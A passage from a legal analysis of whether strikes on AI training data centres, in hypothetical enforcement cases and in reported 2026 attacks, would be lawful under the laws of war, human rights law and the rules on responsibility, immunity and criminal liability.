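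If the enforcers bombed the cluster, they would probably start an armed conflict with the host state. The law of armed conflict would then forbid the bombing because the cluster is not a military objective, and Security Council authorisation to use force would not make it one.

The host could change the cluster's legal status. If its army ordered a version of the model, the cluster would acquire a military purpose. If the host responded to a first raid by moving its air-defence planning onto the company's chips, the cluster would become a military objective through use.

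In Case 3, a defence ministry's cluster would usually meet the test if the ministry wants the model for its armed forces rather than for civilian work such as processing pensions. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a data centre does not qualify merely because it trained a military model in the past. The Intercept (2026) asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, about an Amazon site in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude, the Anthropic model that American forces reportedly used in their strikes on Iran. He answered that the facts at the moment of attack are decisive. The site could be a target if it were still refining a model that the military was using.

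Some methods of stopping a civilian cluster may remain lawful during a conflict, because the ban covers only "attacks", meaning acts of violence. Experts disagree about which cyber operations count, as CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes, so a remote pause that left the hardware intact might be lawful where a missile strike would not be. Troops who reached the building could switch off the cluster, but the 1907 Hague Regulations let them seize or destroy enemy property only if the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The rules are looser at sea, where a belligerent may capture an enemy merchant ship without showing that it is a military objective. Enforcers could therefore take the ship in Case 4 into port if they were in an armed conflict with its flag state.

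### Whether preventing a catastrophe is a military advantage

Supporters of a strike could reply that no military advantage is greater than stopping an enemy from acquiring an unbeatable weapon. A good example is the plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, which belonged to a private company and supplied heavy water for German nuclear research during the Second World War. Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment in February 1943, and American bombers attacked the plant that November, killing about twenty civilians. Germany never came close to a bomb, but the plant would probably pass the modern test, because it was supplying an enemy's weapons research in a war already under way, and an attacker does not have to wait until the weapon exists.

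This reasoning works in Case 3, once there is an armed conflict. It fails in Case 2 because both parts of the definition must apply, and the cluster makes no contribution to military action, even if destroying it would be beneficial. The benefit is also not clearly military. Klonowska and Schmitt take military advantage to mean hindering the enemy's operations or improving one's own, and a company losing control of its model is an accident, not an enemy operation. The advantage must also be definite, and the size of a training run alone cannot establish that.

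The United States reads the definition more broadly than most countries, and also counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Even that reading requires an enemy war effort, which the company in Case 2 is not supporting. Enforcers would also risk treating a whole company as the target. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* discusses 21 Ukrainian strikes connected with a Russian online retailer, and warns that arguments based on a firm's financial importance imply that the firm itself has become a military objective. Enforcers would have to justify attacking each of a developer's buildings separately.

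The reply would also undermine the limit on civilian deaths. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If attackers could count the survival of humanity as part of that advantage, hardly any number of deaths would be excessive.

### If there is no armed conflict

Without an armed conflict, human rights law would govern the operation, and its limits on lethal force by police would protect the staff. It also requires the authorities to have a legal basis for destroying property and to avoid imposing a disproportionate burden on the owner. The host's own statute can supply that basis in Case 1, but a foreign force has none in Case 2.

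Victims abroad may struggle to enforce these rights. In April 1999 NATO bombed the Serbian state television building in Belgrade and killed 16 people. The European Court of Human Rights refused to hear the relatives' complaint in 2001 because the dead had not been within the attacking states' jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a wider view, and said in 2018 that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad if its actions affect their lives directly and foreseeably. However, the Committee's findings do not bind states as a court's judgment does.

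### The first strikes on data centres

Armies first deliberately attacked commercial data centres in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

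The attack seriously impaired two of the three zones of Amazon's cloud in the Emirates (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). Customers normally rely on one zone to take over when another fails. Banks and payment firms had outages, and the region's main taxi app took 48 hours to recover fully (Inverarity, 2026, *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat*). In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites (Mint's *Decoded*).

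Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the centres supported American military and intelligence work. Iran's Fars news agency also said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Amazon declined to comment, and nobody has shown publicly that American forces were using any of the three centres. Klonowska and Schmitt see reason for doubt because the United States generally requires cloud companies to keep government data inside the country or on US military premises.

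The evidence about Tehran is thinner. SMEX, a digital rights group, reported that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres there on 5 March, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. The Jerusalem Post reported that a strike on 11 March hit the data centre of Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. Iran's foreign minister, apparently describing the same attack, said that the building was full of employees (RTHK (2026)). On the narrower reading of the definition, paying soldiers probably sustains the war without contributing effectively to military action.

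Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, consider the Gulf strikes likely war crimes. They had too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran, but thought those risked being indiscriminate. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that a data centre serving both soldiers and civilians may be a legitimate target, whether or not backups exist elsewhere. It gives no verdict on the Gulf strikes.

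In *Bombing Clouds*, written for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, Buzatu (2026) argues that the public record does not show that the Gulf strikes were lawful. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking and must treat it as civilian if doubt remains. Verification is difficult because cloud companies move work between sites and conceal what each site is running.

Buzatu's cautious conclusion is easier to defend, since Iran may have had intelligence it has not published. But Iranian media damaged Iran's case by saying that the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers". Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to know that role before it attacks. Enforcers would face the same difficulty, because they could not tell from satellite images whether an army, a developer or a bank was using the chips.

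Ukraine's strikes in October 2026 came closer to an attack on a training cluster. Its drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, the Russian search and AI company. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that one of them, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex develops its AI model. All three supercomputers shut down, and cleaning soot from the servers could take half a year (UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*).

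President Volodymyr Zelensky called Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centres in Russia a "tit-for-tat response" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. That is a weak legal argument because Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine needs evidence that each site served Russia's armed forces. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the laws of war, said running military AI tools could make a data centre a lawful target, but hosting propaganda accounts would not (UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*).

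### Shared buildings and harm beyond them

If an army uses a tenth of a cluster and civilian customers use the rest, the whole building becomes a military objective under the prevailing view. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* instead assesses the building, the servers and the data separately. This makes more sense for a cyber operation, which can reach particular servers, than for a bombing.

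Lawyers also disagree about how to count damage to the civilian part of the building. The United States and Israel do not count it if the attacker cannot hit one part without the other. The ICRC does count it, so an attacker would have to weigh the loss of the civilian servers against the military gain. Moffet and Travers argue that the mixture of users may itself make a physical attack indiscriminate. The ICRC's position seems the most reasonable. The American and Israeli rule ignores the losses of most of the building's users, while Moffet and Travers's approach would let an army protect its computers by renting space beside a hospital's servers.

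Under both the American and the ICRC views, an attacker must consider foreseeable harm beyond the target. If a strike cuts off a hospital's records and patients die, those deaths count. Disruption to a banking app doesn't count unless it leads to something like severe hunger. Moffet and Travers add that data centres may run the software behind desalination plants and power grids. According to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), the Yandex outages affected glucose monitors, and Yandex also appears to provide email for organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova.

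Attacking a cluster used only to train one model should cause much less harm of this kind than attacking a general cloud site. Attacking its power supply may be a bigger problem, because the same substation could also serve a town. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition bombed Iraqi power stations, and the loss of electricity stopped water pumps and sewage plants.

Enforcers must also take all feasible precautions. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment observed that disabling some of the cooling units can take a data centre offline without hitting the server halls. A cyber operation might do even less harm. The law also requires an effective warning if an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. An hour's notice would let the staff escape, but they might use the time to copy the partly trained model to another site, so enforcers would be tempted to say that circumstances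 never permit a warning.

The host state must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, including keeping military computing separate from civilian services. South Korea, for example, has a separate data centre for defence. If the host neglects this duty, the enforcers must still observe their own.

### Whether engineers lose their protection

Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to support one side in the conflict against the other.

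An engineer at the company in Case 2 meets none of these conditions. Even in Case 3, a civilian employee who trains a military model is more like a worker in an arms factory, who contributes to the war only indirectly. An engineer who operated the finished model during a battle, feeding targets to aircraft, would contribute directly. UNIDIR leaves open whether running a shared data centre could ever be direct participation, and expects the question to become more pressing as armies bring private suppliers' technicians closer to the front. Members of the armed forces who work at the site are combatants and do not have civilians' protection from attack.

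The argument for killing a lead researcher would be that one person's knowledge might decide the war. Some of the experts the ICRC consulted had doubts about this situation, and mentioned the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. In June 2025 Israel killed at least nine Iranian nuclear scientists. But the ICRC's guidance did not adopt an exception for exceptional talent. Such an exception would be dangerous here, because many AI researchers publish their work and move between companies and countries.

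If a data centre is a military objective, enforcers may attack it even while civilian staff are inside, but they must count the staff's likely deaths when deciding whether the harm would be excessive. An obvious precaution is to attack when the fewest people are at work.

### El-Shifa: a factory destroyed on doubtful evidence

On 20 August 1998 American warships fired 13 cruise missiles at El-Shifa, a privately owned pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, and killed a night watchman. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa less than two weeks earlier, killing 224 people. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. It said the factory was involved in making chemical weapons and had links to Osama bin Laden.

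The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the El-Shifa factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials first said that the factory made no commercial medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers, and the UN had approved a contract for it to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq. The US government learned only after the attack that a businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the factory about five months earlier.

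A chemist working for Idris's lawyers later tested samples from the site and found no trace of EMPTA. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed this and none went. In 1999 the American government unfroze about $24 million of Idris's money rather than defend the freeze in court, but it has never admitted a mistake.

Idris's company sued for $50 million in compensation. American courts rejected the claim in 2003 and 2004. They held that the constitution does not require payment for enemy property that the military destroys, and they would not review the president's decision that the factory was enemy property. In a separate case, Idris and the company sought a declaration that the refusal to pay broke international law and a retraction of statements linking him to bin Laden. The full federal appeals court in Washington dismissed that case in 2010,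 holding that whether the attack was justified was a political question for the president and Congress. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

A strike on an AI company could go wrong in much the same way. The target would be a private building with a plausible civilian purpose, the evidence would be technical and partly secret, and the attack would destroy much of what could later prove or disprove the accusation. In Case 2, the owner of the chips might be even less involved in the forbidden work than Idris was accused of being.

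The owner's chances of compensation may depend on which government also objects to the strike. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. China was a permanent member of the Security Council, whereas Sudan was poor and under sanctions. The owner of a destroyed cluster could not easily sue the attacking state in the owner's home courts either, because the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that states are immune in foreign courts for what their armed forces do during an armed conflict, even if those forces committed serious crimes.

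Different legal tests also apply to the state and the commander. A commander who reasonably relied on the information available at the time has not committed a war crime by hitting the wrong building. The state that ordered the strike still needs a valid ground for using force, and a sincere belief that it was under attack is probably not one. The state could therefore owe full compensation for a mistake even if no one is criminally liable for it.

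### Dividing responsibility between an agency and its members

If several states act for an international AI agency, each may blame the others. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations make an organisation responsible for the conduct of troops that a state places at its disposal when the organisation has effective control over that conduct. An agency that chose the target and gave the order to fire would usually meet that test. A government that kept its own chain of command would remain responsible, even if its aircraft carried the agency's emblem.

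The European Court of Human Rights used a looser test in the *Behrami* decision of 2007. In March 2000, boys in Kosovo found unexploded bomblets that NATO had dropped the year before. One boy died and his brother lost his sight. Their father blamed French troops for failing to mark or clear the site. The court held that clearing mines was the UN mission's job. In a joined case, it also attributed NATO-led troops' detention of a man to the UN, because the Security Council kept "ultimate authority and control". The court had no power over the UN, so both claims failed.

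Critics objected that the Security Council had not directed the troops in practice. If its distant authority were enough, states could escape responsibility whenever they obtained a mandate. Later judgments moved towards a test of effective control. In 2011 the same court held Britain responsible for detaining a man in Iraq, although a Council resolution had authorised British forces to intern people there. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men whom Bosnian Serb forces killed after Dutch peacekeepers sent them out of the UN compound at Srebrenica in 1995. It accepted that a state and the UN can both be responsible for the same act.

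An agency can be responsible for an attack that its member states carry out. Under the Commission's articles, an organisation is responsible if it authorises a member to do something that would be unlawful for the organisation itself, and the member does it because of that authorisation. It can also be responsible for knowingly helping with an unlawful act. An honest but mistaken report that a training run exceeded the limit would probably fall outside both rules, and the attacking states would have to answer for relying on it.

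Member states are not automatically liable for an international organisation's wrongs. After the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, Britain's highest court held that creditors could not recover its debts from its member governments. An AI agency with a small budget and no insurance could therefore leave the owner of a multibillion-dollar cluster with a valid claim but no way to collect on it.

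### Immunity

Even if the UN is responsible for a mistake, victims may be unable to sue it, because a 1946 convention gives it immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity. Cholera that UN peacekeepers brought to Haiti in 2010 killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, and an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. Although the convention requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims, it had refused to consider those of the Haitian victims. In December 2016 the Secretary-General apologised for the UN's response and announced a $400 million programme, but governments gave only a small part of the money.

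A new AI agency would not have the UN's immunity unless its founders or the host country granted something similar. The US Supreme Court held in 2019 that many international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover commercial activity. Some immunity is useful, because a developer could otherwise delay every inspection by going to court. But immunity without an alternative to the courts would leave the owner in Case 2 as badly off as Idris, apart from any claim under an investment treaty.

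The treaty could create a fund to which victims of mistaken enforcement could bring claims. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council created a compensation commission that eventually paid out $52.4 billion from Iraqi oil revenue. A fund for mistaken AI enforcement would need money from treaty members in advance and judges who could see secret evidence. It would also make governments more careful, since they would share the cost of a mistaken strike.

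### Personal criminal liability

Leaders who order an unlawful strike could face prosecution for the crime of aggression. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, bombarding another state's territory can be an act of aggression. Only people who control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime. This excludes pilots and inspectors, and probably the head of an AI agency unless that person was in effect directing a state. The attack must also be a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. A single missile fired at an empty building may fall short of this threshold, and a serious dispute over consent or self-defence would help the accused.

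The International Criminal Court cannot prosecute nationals of states outside the Rome Statute for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States and China, which would lead enforcement under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, are not parties to the Statute, and either could veto a referral.

War crimes charges are a greater risk, because the court can prosecute anyone who commits war crimes on a member state's territory, whatever their nationality. An honest mistake about what a building contains is usually a defence. But enforcers might attack the cluster in Case 2 knowing that it serves only civilians, because they believe the model is too dangerous to exist. They would then have made no mistake of fact, and wrongly believing that the law allowed the attack is not normally an excuse.
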